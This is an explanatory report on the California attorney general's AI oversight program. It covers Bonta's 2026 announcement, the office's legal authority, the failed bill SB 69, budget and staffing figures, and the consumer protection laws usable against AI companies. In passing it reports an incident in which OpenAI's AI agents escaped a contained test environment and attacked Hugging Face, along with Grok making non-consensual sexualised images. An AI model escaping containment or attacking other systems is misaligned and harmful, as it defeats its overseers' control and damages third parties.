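# The California attorney general's AI oversight program

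## What did the attorney general announce in February 2026?

California attorney general Rob Bonta named the "AI oversight, accountability and regulation program" in an interview with Reuters on 17 February 2026. The program is an effort to build his office's own expertise in artificial intelligence. The office enforces California's consumer protection and privacy laws, and its authority extends to OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, which is based in San Francisco. Bonta said very little about the program, and almost nothing more has become public since. The other evidence is indirect, such as the law on how the office organises itself, a 2025 hiring plan, job notices and the AI cases the office has pursued.

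### The interview

Reuters reports in the opening line of *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026) that Bonta "is building" an AI accountability program, which the headline calls a "unit". In the only other sentence about the program, Bonta says the office is using it for "beefing up" its in-house expertise. Reuters spoke to Bonta and Connecticut Attorney General William Tong in downtown San Francisco, and most of the reported conversation concerned particular companies.

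These wordings differ slightly. "Building" suggests something unfinished, while "beefing up" expertise through a program suggests that the program already existed. A "unit" would have staff and a place on the organisation chart. Bonta's own word, "program", is less specific, because California's government uses it for almost anything. An older state budget page, *0820 Department of Justice*, describes the attorney general as ensuring that state laws are enforced "through the diverse programs of the Department of Justice". Bonta may therefore have meant either a new team or hiring and training within existing teams. The headline suggests a new team, but the wording is Reuters' rather than Bonta's.

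The article does not give the program's start date, head, staff size, budget or legal basis. The only legal detail it includes is that the legislature was considering a bill to require the office to set up such a program. One such bill, SB 69, had been in committee since 29 August 2025, according to the bill tracker run by the news site CalMatters, so it was not the legal basis for what Bonta was building.

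In the same interview, Bonta discussed cases that give some idea of what the expertise was for. One involved xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, whose chatbot Grok had produced sexualised images of real people without their consent. The office had sent xAI a letter in January and was still seeking confirmation that the conduct had stopped. Bonta said that stopping would not give the company "a pass" on what it had already done. He also called it unacceptable for chatbots to have sexually explicit conversations with young people or to tell them how to commit suicide. After Bonta's office helped oversee OpenAI's restructuring in 2025, state authorities told the company that California had an "ongoing interest" in the safety of its products.

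Bonta also warned against giving Congress sole authority over AI, citing its past gridlock on data protection. Tong called the harm from AI and social media "the consumer protection fight of our time" and expected it to become bigger than the opioid fight, in which the states jointly pursued drug companies. Reuters reported no equivalent program in Connecticut and no joint plan between the two states.

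### What a state attorney general is

Every American state has an attorney general, who gives legal advice to the state's agencies and represents the public interest on behalf of all citizens, according to a handbook chapter by Emily Myers of the attorneys general's national association (*Status in State Government*, 2021). In a case against an AI company, the office represents the public interest. It acts for the people of California as a whole and does not need an injured customer to hire it.

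The *California Constitution* makes the attorney general the "chief law officer of the State", with a duty to see that the laws are "uniformly and adequately enforced" and direct supervision over every district attorney and sheriff. In practice the attorney general is separate from the governor, although the same provision opens with the words "Subject to the powers and duties of the Governor". Voters elect the attorney general to a four-year term, with a limit of two terms, according to Ballotpedia's *Attorney General of California*. Bonta, a Democrat, took office in April 2021, and the post was next on the ballot on 3 November 2026, less than nine months after the interview.

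This separation is normal in the United States. In 48 states the attorney general does not serve at the governor's will, according to a law-school text, Open Casebook's *The Structure of the Office of the Attorney General*. Defenders of this arrangement, which lawyers call a divided executive, value it as a check on any officer who overreaches. Its drawbacks are that a divided government may act less vigorously and that voters may find it harder to know whom to blame. In California, the governor signs or vetoes AI bills, and a separately elected attorney general, who may see things differently, decides how hard to enforce those that pass.

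The attorney general's office is also the California Department of Justice, and its website carries both names. The State of California's *Government Code* puts the department under the attorney general's "direction and control". Under the State of California's *Cal. Gov. Code § 15001*, the department consists of the Office of the Attorney General and any divisions, bureaus, sections or other units the attorney general creates. Bonta could therefore set up an AI team on his own authority, so the lack of a law behind the program does not show that it doesn't exist. A later attorney general could disband the team just as easily. New posts, however, need a budget.

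### How a civil case runs

The office's consumer lawyers can bring criminal charges, but much of their work is civil, meaning they ask a court for money or an order and nobody risks prison. A civil matter often moves from a letter to a subpoena to a lawsuit, and ends in a court order or settlement. The office can skip steps, and many matters never reach a judge.

In January 2026, Bonta sent xAI a cease-and-desist letter, a written demand that the recipient stop doing something the sender believes to be illegal. In a newsletter, the California Department of Justice described the letter as "ordering the company to immediately halt" the creation and spread of the images. "Ordering" overstates the letter's force. A letter puts a company on notice and makes ignorance a poor excuse later, but only a court can compel the company to obey. This is why the office was still in discussions with xAI and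 waiting for confirmation when Bonta spoke to Reuters a month later.

An investigative subpoena has more force. It is a formal demand for documents or testimony, and the office can issue it before any lawsuit. The office served one on OpenAI at the end of September 2026, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). The month before, it had announced a formal investigation into an incident in which OpenAI's AI agents escaped a contained environment and attacked Hugging Face, an AI platform. A subpoena does not mean that the office has decided anyone broke the law. In November, Bonta served one on the chipmaker Nvidia about whether its chips or confidential information had gone to China and whether it had misled investors. He wrote in the California Department of Justice's *Read the California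 DOJ Weekly Newsletter* (2026) that the answers would help the office "evaluate whether Nvidia's actions violated California law".

Less than seven weeks after the OpenAI subpoena, Bonta sued the company. The California Department of Justice's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) says the lawsuit alleges that OpenAI misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. The office has the burden of proving these claims, and at that stage no court had ruled on them.

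If the office wins such a case, the court has two main remedies. It can issue an injunction, which orders a company to do something or stop doing it, and a company that defies the order risks punishment for contempt. It can also impose a civil penalty, a noncriminal fine paid to the state. The parties can settle at any point, usually for a payment and promises about future conduct. Some settlements include restitution, which is money returned to the people who lost it. A recruitment notice from the California Department of Justice (2026) lists "negotiating and drafting settlement and restitution plans" among a consumer lawyer's typical duties.

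Technical knowledge matters most in the middle of this sequence, because a lawyer who does not know what records an AI company keeps about its tests will have trouble requesting the right ones, and the company has little reason to help.

### The plan in 2025

Months before the announcement, at a legal conference on 9 September 2025, Bonta said that developers and users of AI tools could be liable if the tools caused harm. He also wanted California to take the lead while the federal government did not act, especially in protecting children. The word "patchwork" in the title of Miller (2025), *Calif. AG defends 'patchwork' of state regulations around AI*, refers to a common complaint that companies cannot easily follow different rules in every state. Bonta answered that waiting also carried a risk, saying, "You don't want to squander an opportunity to do it right."

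Miller reports Bonta's remarks on who should regulate and who might be liable, but does not mention new staff. Two months later, lawyers at the firm Jenner & Block described the staffing plan in a note to clients dated 13 November, *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps*. Cease, Weaver and colleagues (2025) wrote that Bonta had "recently announced" that his office would hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists" to help enforce the AI laws that California had just passed.

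The main one of these was SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, a safety law for developers of the most capable models. Most of its duties took effect on 1 January 2026, almost seven weeks before Bonta spoke to Reuters. The law sets penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Cease and colleagues identified compliance dates under the state's AI laws that extend into 2028.

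The evidence for the hiring plan is second-hand. Cease and colleagues put "investigative technologists" in quotation marks, presumably quoting a source, but they do not say where or when Bonta made the announcement. Their note links to the bills it discusses but not to the announcement, and no original has been found. The plan is still probably real, since a law firm has little to gain from inventing one and the plan is consistent with the February interview. The number of technologists, the hiring timeline and their place in the office remain unknown.

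The work of such technologists is easier to establish because other offices already employ them. The Colorado Attorney General's Office advertised a post in March 2025, and its listing, *Technologist* (2025), describes the holder as an expert in technology and digital markets who works alongside the lawyers. The work includes investigating technology and explaining it. An "investigative" technologist in California would presumably do much the same, with an emphasis on gathering evidence.

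The case for hiring technologists had come up in Sacramento that summer, in the debate over SB 69. The Consumer Federation of America's *SB 69 Letter of Support* (2025) used discrimination as an example. The law already forbids bias in lending, employment and health care, but when an AI system makes or shapes the decision, an enforcer must understand how the system works, know what evidence to collect, and then use it to prove that discrimination occurred. The federation argued that this often takes technologists. It is an advocacy group and was promoting the bill, but its point is hard to dispute. Legislative staff made a similar point in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 69 (McNerney)* (2025), which warned that applying existing laws to new and complex uses of AI "may demand significant subject matter expertise".

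The 2025 hiring plan and the 2026 program are probably the same effort, since both concern in-house expertise and they are only about three months apart. However, no known statement by Bonta or the office connects them.

### The program's name since February

No later press release, web page or job notice is known to use the program's name. The name's absence is stronger evidence in some of these places than in others.

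The closest thing to evidence of the program is the recruitment notice posted on 11 March 2026, 22 days after the interview. The Consumer Protection Section wanted "technology lawyers" for investigations and enforcement under the state's consumer protection, privacy and technology laws. The post was for a senior lawyer who could handle cases likely to reach the highest courts. The section's list of subjects includes artificial intelligence, online safety and "algorithmic discrimination and coercion", but also debt collection, for-profit schools and tenant protection. The California Department of Justice does not mention an AI program in the notice. If the program belongs to a section of the department, it is most likely this one. The section's lawyers also propose legislation and review draft regulations, which may explain why the program's title includes the word "regulation" even though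 the office mostly enforces rules other people write.

The California Department of Justice's *Current DAG Vacancies* (2026) had 21 entries on 26 June for deputy attorneys general, as the department calls its lawyers. They covered fields from cannabis control to antitrust, but none was for an AI program or section. The department's 21 August list had 19 entries, again with nothing on AI. Both lists are limited evidence. Neither has an opening in the Consumer Protection Section, so a program inside that section would not have appeared. Both also cover only lawyers' jobs, so the department would have advertised for technologists elsewhere.

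The office's website is slightly better evidence. The menu beside the September release on OpenAI lists eleven entries under "What We're Working On", including housing, health care, immigration and an Office of Gun Violence Prevention. The menu isn't a full directory, but it shows the efforts the office most wants visitors to see, and it has no entry for AI even though AI was by then taking up a good deal of Bonta's time.

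Bonta made the same point that day at a conference held by the entertainment news site TheWrap, where he called scrutiny of AI companies "a top priority for our office" and "all hands on deck" (Cheng 2026, *Rob Bonta*). He said the office was looking "very closely" at OpenAI and Anthropic. These phrases describe an effort by the whole office, which might mean that the program had become part of its ordinary work, or only that Bonta was speaking to a general audience.

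His newsletter of 22 November also credits "my office" for the OpenAI lawsuit and the Nvidia subpoena, without mentioning an AI program. The same issue does name another California Department of Justice program, Eradication and Prevention of Illicit Cannabis, and reports nearly one million plants destroyed and 221 arrests in 22 counties during 2026. Nobody outside the office can yet give even a short account like this of the AI program.

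## Does any law define the program?

No California law defines the program or requires the office to have one. The legislature came closest with SB 69, a bill by Senator Jerry McNerney, a Democrat from Pleasanton, which would have required the attorney general to build AI expertise and report on it every year. The bill died in 2026 without a full Assembly vote. It has no legal effect on the program Bonta is building, but it is the only official description of what such a program might contain.

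### What SB 69 would have required

The bill would have added one short section to the Government Code. GovBuddy's *SB 69* (2025), a page from a bill-tracking service, reproduces that section in full. The section would have required the attorney general to set up a lasting program that would "build internal expertise in artificial intelligence", covering the technology's uses and risks, what it means for regulation, and its effect on civil rights. It would not have created any offence, fine or new investigative power, or changed AI companies' legal duties.

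The next clause lists four things the program must include and lets the office add others. One is "designating a team or office" responsible for legal and policy questions about AI. Staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described this to members as creating a specialised team. That overstates the text, because an attorney general could have designated a few lawyers who already worked in the Consumer Protection Section.

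The wording on staffing is just as loose. The office had to arrange the "recruiting or training" of legal and technical staff who understood AI, machine learning (software that learns patterns from data) and automated decision systems, which make or shape decisions such as who gets a loan. The bill set no minimum number of staff, and the "or" meant the office could have trained existing employees and hired nobody.

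Under the other two items, the office would have worked with universities, civil rights organisations and technical experts on "evidence-based analysis" of AI systems, and with other state agencies. The bill's list of agencies is open-ended. It names the Department of Technology and the Government Operations Agency, but not Cal OES, the emergency services office that now receives AI safety incident reports under SB 53.

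The last clause required a public report to the legislature by 1 July 2027 and every year after. Each report had to describe the department's work under the section and the main developments in AI law and policy, and to recommend any further oversight or safeguards the state needed. In the bill's text, the July 2027 date applies only to the first report, although GovBuddy's summary gives it as the date for completing the program. The bill set no deadline for choosing the team.

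Bonta's "AI oversight, accountability and regulation program" has the same stated purpose as SB 69, in-house expertise, but a broader name. "Oversight" and "accountability" suggest action against companies, whereas SB 69 was about learning. Recruitment is the only one of the bill's requirements that publicly appears in the office's own plans. The office reportedly meant to hire technologists in 2025, and it advertised for technology lawyers in March 2026. It is unknown whether the program has a designated team or works with academics or civil rights groups.

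### How the bill failed

SB 69 had two earlier subjects, both unrelated to AI, and CalMatters' *SB 69* (2025) preserves the successive texts. When McNerney introduced the bill in January 2025, it would have changed who represented the community of Mountain House on a regional rail board. In March he replaced that with changes to Clean Cars 4 All, a state program that helps lower-income residents trade in polluting cars. The AI text was added on 23 June, after the bill had moved to the Assembly. This practice, known in Sacramento as "gut and amend", lets a legislator take up a new subject late in the year without starting a new bill.

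The Senate never voted on the AI program. It passed SB 69 by 35 to 0 on 28 May 2025, according to LegiScan's *CA SB69* (2025), but the bill was then about car subsidies. The Assembly privacy committee's analysis of the AI version shows that tally at the top. If the Assembly had passed the AI version, the Senate would have had to approve the new text.

The list of supporters is misleading in the same way. The privacy committee's analysis names three, including the California Electric Transportation Coalition and the Union of Concerned Scientists. Both were already on the Senate's list in May, when the bill was about cars, so they had probably not taken a position on AI expertise. The third, Transparency Coalition.ai, argued that the department could fall behind the private sector without its own experts. Three days after the hearing, more support came in TechEquity Action's *Support for SB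 69 (McNerney) Artificial intelligence program* (2025), the joint letter also signed by the Consumer Federation of America, a labour federation and two civic groups.

Only two committees approved the AI version. The privacy committee voted 14 to 0 for it on 8 July. The Judiciary Committee voted 12 to 0 on 15 July and recommended the bill for the consent calendar, a list of uncontested bills. No opponent had registered with the privacy committee. There is no sign that Attorney General Bonta asked for the law. He had not registered as a supporter with the privacy committee, and its staff called the bill "author-sponsored", meaning that the idea was McNerney's own and no agency or outside group had brought it to him.

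The bill probably stalled because of its cost. On 20 August the Assembly Appropriations Committee put it on the suspense file, where costly bills wait until the committee decides on them together. The office had estimated costs in the millions of dollars a year and said it could not carry out the bill without new funding, according to the Assembly Committee on Appropriations' *SB 69 (McNerney)* (2025). The committee's staff also noted that an expert report commissioned by Governor Gavin Newsom and published that June dealt mostly with regulating AI companies and did not address the government's own need for expertise. McNerney therefore could not use the report to support the bill. The committee held the bill on 29 August, and the official history gives no reason.

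SB 69 could still advance after the hold, because California's legislature works in two-year sessions and a bill that has passed one house can stay pending until the session ends. That is probably why Reuters described a bill as under consideration in February 2026, almost six months after the last action on SB 69.

SB 69 failed to pass before the legislative session ended in 2026. The session closed with the governor's signing deadline of 30 September, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026), and unfinished bills do not carry over into the next session. CARB, the state's clean-air regulator, had followed the bill because of the car program and labels it "Dead" on its page, *2025 – Senate Bill 69* (2025). The CalMatters page lists the bill as "In Progress", but that status does not mean it can still be revived.

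### The search for a successor

No successor to SB 69 had appeared by 8 December 2026, the day after the new session opened, though legislators can still introduce bills in early 2027. The session's first AI bills target developers. Senator Josh Becker's bill is meant to slow the use of AI to build more advanced AI, and Bonta appeared beside him to support it, according to The San Francisco Focal's *California Lawmakers Move to Curb Self-Improving AI with New Oversight Bills* (2026). McNerney has proposed a temporary pause on self-improving AI. KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) describes a package that also covers safety standards and emergency shutdown plans. Neither article mentions a program to build expertise in the attorney general's office.

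McNerney seems to have turned to a different answer to the state's lack of expertise. In June, *California lawmakers partner on pair of AI regulation bills* (Webster, 2026) covered two bills to set standards for independent assessments of AI systems, and McNerney appears to be one of the two lawmakers behind them. One of his December bills would require outside evaluators to provide continuous human oversight of AI development. Outside evaluators could give the state technical findings it cannot produce itself, but they would not replace staff who can tell a lawyer which records to demand or whether a company's answer makes sense.

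If a new version of SB 69 passes, it will go to Xavier Becerra, Bonta's predecessor as attorney general. Becerra won the governorship in November with nearly 60% of the vote, according to *Xavier Becerra elected as California's next governor, AP projects* (Bradley and Fortin-Caldera, 2026).

### How the program can exist without a law

As chief law officer, the attorney general has a constitutional duty to see that state laws are "uniformly and adequately enforced", but the duty leaves most of the means open. The privacy committee's staff listed a dozen AI bills then before the legislature, including ones on price-fixing algorithms, companion chatbots and deceptive election content. Most would have given the attorney general something new to enforce. The staff wrote that specialised legal and technical knowledge "may be necessary" to enforce such laws uniformly and adequately.

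If that is right, an attorney general who builds AI expertise is carrying out an existing duty and needs no further permission. The Government Code already lets the attorney general create units, so SB 69 would have required something the law already allowed.

This authority covers only how the office organises its work, so Bonta cannot give the program's staff legal powers the office lacks. They can use the office's current powers, such as investigative subpoenas, to enforce existing laws. The program cannot write binding rules for AI companies unless a statute authorises the office to do so.

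The California Department of Justice can still do much under its existing authority. No law on an AI program was in force when it sued OpenAI in November 2026, and it did not need one to bring the case.

### A statute or an internal program?

McNerney argued that state institutions "lack the capacity and expertise to fully understand these powerful technologies" and that a statute should close the gap. A statute would also set the program's scope in law. SB 69 listed civil rights among the subjects staff had to understand, and civil rights groups among those the office had to work with. Under an internal program, an attorney general who preferred to focus on cybersecurity, for example, could neglect discrimination cases without telling anyone.

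A statute also has the advantage of permanence, because only the legislature can repeal it. But SB 69 would have given the program fairly weak protection. It set no minimum staff and no penalty for neglect, so a later attorney general hostile to the program could have complied by naming one lawyer as the "team", running a training course and sending the legislature a few pages a year. The bill also appropriated no money, although TechEquity Action and its co-signers wrote that it would provide extra resources to hire technologists. At most, it would have helped the office argue for money in later budget talks.

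The case for an internal program is that the attorney general can create one quickly and at his own discretion. Bonta did not need a majority in either house, and he could go ahead after the Appropriations Committee had stopped SB 69. A statute would not necessarily have been much slower. If SB 69 had passed in 2025, it would ordinarily have taken effect on 1 January 2026, about seven weeks before Bonta named his program. But the legislature did not pass it, so waiting for a statute would have meant having no program.

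Discretion is useful because the problems change quickly. In January 2026 the office was dealing with sexualised images from Grok, and by autumn it was investigating AI agents that had escaped a test environment. An attorney general can move staff between such cases without waiting for the legislature to amend a law. This is a stronger argument against a detailed statute than against SB 69, whose text was broad enough to cover both problems. An office might also not want companies to know how many of its staff can read their code. But the bill required only a description of activities, and Bonta already announces subpoenas in press releases.

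On balance, SB 69 would have limited the office's freedom only slightly and given the program modest protection. Its reporting clause was the most valuable.

### The missing report

An internal program does not have to report regularly to the public. Legislators can question the office at budget hearings, and anyone can request documents under the state's public records law, although the office can withhold investigation files. Both routes require someone to know what to ask for. SB 69 would have required an annual report on both the program's work and the new laws the attorney general wanted.

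The bill's failure does not explain why the office has published so little. Even if SB 69 had become law, the first report would not have been due until July 2027. Bonta could have described the program at any time in 2026, and he could still publish a yearly report voluntarily.

Bonta will have time to do so, because he won a second full term on 3 November 2026. He led the Republican Michael Gates by 63.6% to 36.4% in the early count, according to the Daily Bruin's *Rob Bonta wins another term as California attorney general* (2026). The secretary of state had until 11 December to certify the results, as CalMatters' *Live California election results* (2026) noted, but with a margin that wide the outcome was not in doubt. Gates, a city administrator who had served briefly in Donald Trump's Justice Department, according to Law360's *Calif. AG Rob Bonta Wins 2nd Term Over Michael Gates*, had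 promised more money for local law enforcement. The Daily Bruin reports no position of his on AI, but had he won, he could have closed the program in his first week.

Bonta's new term runs from January 2027 to January 2031, and the two-term limit prevents him from running again. Until then, the program's survival depends mostly on whether he stays in office and wants the program to continue. SB 69 would have required four public reports from him in that time.

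## How many people work on AI, and who pays for them?

The program's headcount and budget are not known. The nearest figures are for posts for enforcing particular AI laws. The 2026-27 state budget appears to fund 12 of these in the attorney general's office, at a first-year cost of $3.4 million. Including a related law on social media warnings brings the total to 14 posts and $4 million. These figures don't establish the program's size, because the posts may not belong to it and it may rely on staff in posts unrelated to AI laws.

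### The office's own estimate

In August 2025 the office told the Assembly Committee on Appropriations that a general AI program under SB 69 would take 28 positions and cost $3.8 million in 2025-26, then $7 million a year. The money would have come from the General Fund, which holds most of the state's tax revenue. The first figure probably covers about half a year, because California's fiscal year starts on 1 July and the bill would ordinarily have taken effect in January 2026.

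The 28 posts would have been split among the Public Rights Division, the Criminal Law Division, the Office of General Counsel and the Divisions of Operations. The Public Rights Division handles consumer protection, civil rights and antitrust, and the Criminal Law Division has a cybercrime section, according to Senate Budget and Fiscal Review Subcommittee No. 5's *Subcommittee No. 5 Agenda* (2026). The other two presumably serve the department itself, so some of the new staff would have supported colleagues instead of investigating companies. The estimate also included outside consultants to advise and train the AI staff.

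SB 69 set no minimum number of staff, so the estimate is better read as the office's view of what a serious program needed. An office facing new work has good reason to ask for as much as it needs.

In May 2025, Bloomberg Government's *California's AI bills run up against cash-strapped state budget* predicted that the August appropriations hearings would bring cuts to save money. SB 69 stalled at one of those hearings. Six months later, Bonta was building a program anyway, presumably without the $7 million a year or the 28 new people.

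### Posts for particular laws

Governor Gavin Newsom's January 2026 budget proposal included funding for staff to work on individual laws. Assembly Budget Subcommittee No. 6 on Public Safety's *Hearing Agenda* (2026), for a 13 April hearing, lists the exact amounts.

| Law | Posts | 2026-27 | Each later year | Source of money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | 8 | $2,204,000 | $2,137,000 | General Fund |
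| AI Transparency Act | 4 | $1,210,000 | $1,176,000 | Unfair Competition Law Fund |
| **The two AI laws** | **12** | **$3,414,000** | **$3,313,000** | |
| Social media warning labels | 2 | $595,000 | $581,000 | Unfair Competition Law Fund |
| **All three laws** | **14** | **$4,009,000** | **$3,894,000** | |

The AI Transparency Act requires companies to disclose when AI has created or altered content. The warning-label law requires social media platforms to warn users about harm to young people's mental health. Since the warning-label law is not an AI law, 12 is the better count. The argument for 14 is that the office expects the warning-label cases to need computer science experts, and people who can investigate a social media platform could probably help investigate a chatbot.

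The 12 posts are separate from the 28 in the SB 69 estimate, and their total yearly cost is a little under half as much. The office would have needed people to enforce SB 53 whether or not SB 69 passed. It had apparently priced this work separately, since staff of Senate Budget and Fiscal Review Subcommittee No. 5 noted that the requests roughly matched the costs estimated while the legislature was considering each bill. If SB 69 had also passed with full funding, the office might have had about 40 new AI posts.

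The new money became available only on 1 July 2026, more than four months after Bonta spoke to Reuters and six months after most of SB 53's duties took effect. Unless the office found other funds, existing staff did the work until then, including the January letter to xAI.

### The enacted budget

In the spring, committee staff in both houses recommended leaving the three requests open. The Assembly then accepted all three at the governor's proposed amounts. The *2026-27 Assembly Democratic Budget Plan*, from Assembly Budget Subcommittee No. 6 on Public Safety, marks each one "Approve as Budgeted".

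The plan that the two houses agreed on in June also included them. The Assembly Budget Committee's *Floor Report of the 2026-27 Budget* (2026) lists eight positions for SB 53 and two for the warning labels. It lists the full $1.2 million for the AI Transparency Act but doesn't give a number of positions. The figure of four positions for that law therefore comes only from the January request, though the office would probably have kept them if it received the full sum.

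The summary of the enacted budget is less specific. The California State Budget's *Criminal Justice and Judicial Branch* includes the AI laws in a single $13.5 million item for "various chaptered legislation", meaning bills that have become law. The item also covers public safety and consumer protection, with no breakdown of the amount.

The June list has 11 entries that give the office money to carry out specific laws, including the three in the table. They total $13.5 million, of which $10.4 million is from the General Fund. The enacted item matches both figures. All three requests almost certainly received full funding, because a cut to any of them would have needed a matching increase elsewhere in the list.

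### What the new staff would do

The eight people working on SB 53 would review whistleblower complaints, prepare an annual report on them for the legislature, and enforce the law. The four working on the AI Transparency Act would monitor whether companies comply and pursue those that don't.

To justify the second request, the office told Assembly Budget Subcommittee No. 6 on Public Safety that it "currently lacks the legal and technical resources necessary" to evaluate AI disclosures, detect violations and investigate deceptive AI practices on the scale the law required. The statement fits what Bonta told Reuters in February and suggests that much of the program had yet to be built, though departments asking for money tend to stress what they lack.

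The committee papers don't list job titles for the AI posts. Two other requests, one to enforce a law on companies that manage prescription drug benefits and one to pursue illegal online gambling, were each for two deputy attorneys general and a legal secretary. On that pattern, about eight of the 12 AI posts would be for lawyers and the rest for secretaries, with none for the "investigative technologists" the office reportedly planned to hire in 2025. The AI requests may well have a different mix, but 12 posts does not necessarily mean 12 AI experts.

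The office told the subcommittee that it would need outside consultants with "deep technical expertise" for SB 53 investigations. It put their cost at $250,000, based partly on what it was already paying consultants. For the warning-label cases, it expected to pay expert witnesses $500 to $1,000 an hour, or more, for 150 to 300 hours a year. It budgeted $150,000 for them, enough for 300 hours at $500 or 150 hours at $1,000.

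At the same rates, the SB 53 money would buy between 250 and 500 hours, at most a quarter of the roughly 2,000 hours a full-time employee works in a year. That might be enough to help lawyers draft a subpoena and understand the answers. It would cover little of the work in a contested lawsuit against a large AI company, where experts have to study the evidence, write reports and testify. Consultants let the office choose a different specialist for each case, but they take much of what they learn with them when they leave, which is a weakness for a program meant to build expertise inside the office.

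### Taxes and old penalties

The SB 53 posts depend on the General Fund, which also pays for schools, prisons and health care. The Legislative Analyst's Office, the legislature's nonpartisan fiscal adviser, warned in *The 2026-27 Budget* (2026) that deficits over several years had left the state with "no capacity for new ongoing commitments". The warning came in a discussion of firearms programs, but eight permanent posts are also an ongoing commitment. The legislature funded them anyway. The amount is tiny relative to the state budget, but governments cut many small items.

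The Unfair Competition Law Fund pays for the other six posts. It receives penalties from cases under the state's false advertising rules and the Unfair Competition Law, a general ban on unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The attorney general can use the money to investigate and prosecute violations of consumer protection law. Penalties from earlier cases will therefore fund enforcement of the AI Transparency Act.

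This arrangement saves taxpayers money, and successful cases can refill the account. Staff of Senate Budget and Fiscal Review Subcommittee No. 5 expected proceeds from gambling cases to help pay for the gambling work in the long term, and penalties from AI companies could help pay for the AI work. But income from lawsuits is irregular. An office that pays its staff partly from penalties also has some incentive to choose cases against defendants with money over cases where a court order to stop the conduct would help the public more.

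The account has been shrinking fast, mainly because the state lent $130 million of it to the General Fund in 2024-25 and another $150 million in 2025-26. The Senate subcommittee's agenda listed a year-end balance of $216 million for 2024-25 and projected $39 million for 2025-26 and $1.9 million for 2026-27.

The second loan explains most of the first drop, which is $177 million, but not the further fall of about $37 million in 2026-27. The agenda mentions no new loan for that year, so the account was apparently on course to spend much more than it took in.

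A balance of $1.9 million is only slightly more than the six posts cost in a year, about $1.8 million. The fund also pays for the new gambling team, at about $1.1 million a year, and for part of the office's litigation against the federal government. If penalties fell short, all three would have to share what was left.

The General Fund still owes the account $280 million. Repayment is due around 2027-28, but no date is mandatory, and a deficit could lead the state to delay. The projection dates from March 2026, and one large settlement could change it. Even so, long-term funding for the six permanent posts is not assured.

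### How small the numbers are

Newsom's January proposal would have given the office 6,093 positions, 11 fewer than the year before, according to the Legislative Analyst's Office. The 12 AI posts are about one in 500 of these, and their cost is roughly 0.3% of the $1.3 billion then proposed for the office.

That comparison understates the attention AI gets, because much of the office does work other than bringing cases against companies, such as running forensic laboratories, enforcing firearms laws and keeping the state's criminal records. The Division of Legal Services, with proposed spending of $691 million, is a fairer comparison. If all the AI money went there, it would be about 0.5% of the division's spending.

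Antitrust is another comparison, since it also involves complex cases against large companies. In May 2026 the office asked for 16 additional antitrust posts for 2026-27, costing $4.1 million, according to MLex's *Calif. DOJ requests $4.1m for 16 antitrust limited-term positions in 2026-27* (2026). The request rose to 34 posts and $8.6 million in 2027-28, then fell to 23 posts by 2029-30. At its peak, this increase alone would be nearly three times the AI staffing, although the antitrust posts are temporary.

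The enacted budget included $14.3 million for antitrust work in 2026-27, more than requested. The California State Budget summary does not explain the difference, but earlier antitrust funding of $8 million a year may account for much of it. That funding covers cases in technology, oil and agriculture, so some antitrust lawyers may investigate AI companies without being counted as AI staff.

### Posts, people and cases

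The office can hire someone for a budgeted post, but the post may still be vacant. Vacancies are common in California's government. In January 2026, the California State Budget proposed eliminating 6,002 vacant positions across the state, beginning in 2025-26. The March advertisement for technology lawyers in the Consumer Protection Section shows that the office was recruiting, but not that it hired anyone. The advertisement also appeared before the legislature had approved the AI posts, so it may have been for an existing job.

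The budget papers also do not link the new posts to the cases against xAI or OpenAI, or identify the section whose lawyers sign the office's AI filings. The Senate agenda of 5 March, just over two weeks after Bonta's interview, lists 25 sections across the office's civil law, criminal law and public rights divisions. None is devoted to AI, though the list would not show a smaller team within a section.

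Several of these sections could take AI cases. Consumer Protection is the obvious choice for cases about misleading statements about a product. Civil Rights Enforcement could take a case about a biased hiring tool, and the Cybercrime Section could help investigate AI agents that attack another company's systems. If the work is spread out this way, the program might be a handful of people who advise colleagues in other sections, and the number of people working on AI could be much larger than the program's own staff.

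The office can spend much more on an issue than the state earmarks for it, as it did with its cases against the federal government. In 2024-25 the state had set aside about $7.5 million for those cases, but staff spent 92,212 hours on them, at a cost of about $20.4 million, according to Assembly Budget Subcommittee No. 6 on Public Safety. The 2025 budget then added 44 positions. An attorney general can evidently assign staff to urgent work before asking for new positions, and Bonta may have done so with AI.

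## Which laws can the office use against an AI company?

The office can use two kinds of law against an AI company. General laws on business conduct, most of them decades old, cover the widest range of behaviour and can bring the largest penalties. Statutes passed since 2024 deal specifically with AI, give companies exact duties, and produce documents that the office can later use as evidence.

### The Unfair Competition Law

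Section 17200 of California's Business and Professions Code bans any "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business act or practice". Courts treat the three adjectives as separate grounds, called prongs, and the office needs to prove only one.

A business practice that breaks almost any other law also violates the unlawful prong of California's Unfair Competition Law, as the California Supreme Court explained in *Cel-Tech Communications v. Los Angeles Cellular* (1999). The other law doesn't need a penalty of its own. This is useful to the office because the legislature has created at least one AI duty without saying who should enforce it.

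Under the fraudulent prong, the office has to show only that a practice was likely to deceive the public. It does not have to prove, as a victim would in an ordinary fraud case, that the defendant lied knowingly, or that the victim believed the lie and lost something by it. If a company advertised a chatbot as safe for children while its own tests suggested otherwise, the office could win without producing a parent who had read the advertisement.

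The unfair prong is the least settled. *Cel-Tech* set a test for disputes between competitors but left the test for consumer cases open, and lower courts have since used several. Some courts weigh a practice's harm against its usefulness. Others consider whether the practice offends a policy that the legislature has written into law. This prong matters most for conduct that breaks no specific rule and involves no false statement, such as releasing a model after too little testing.

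The false advertising law, section 17500 of the same code, covers untrue or misleading statements made to sell something. It applies if the company knew the statement was untrue or misleading, or could have found out with reasonable care. False advertising also counts as unfair competition, so a court can penalise the same statement under both laws, with a penalty of up to $2,500 per violation under each.

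The office can ask for an injunction, restitution and civil penalties under either law. Private plaintiffs cannot obtain the penalties, and since Proposition 64, a 2004 ballot measure, they can sue only if they have lost money or property. The office does not have to show any loss, which helps in cases about free chatbots.

District attorneys and some city and county lawyers can bring the same cases. In 2024, San Francisco's city attorney brought one against websites that make fake nude images of real people. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *California AI Transparency Act* (2026) cites that complaint for its figure of over 200 million visits to such sites in six months.

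### Nuisance, antitrust and charity law

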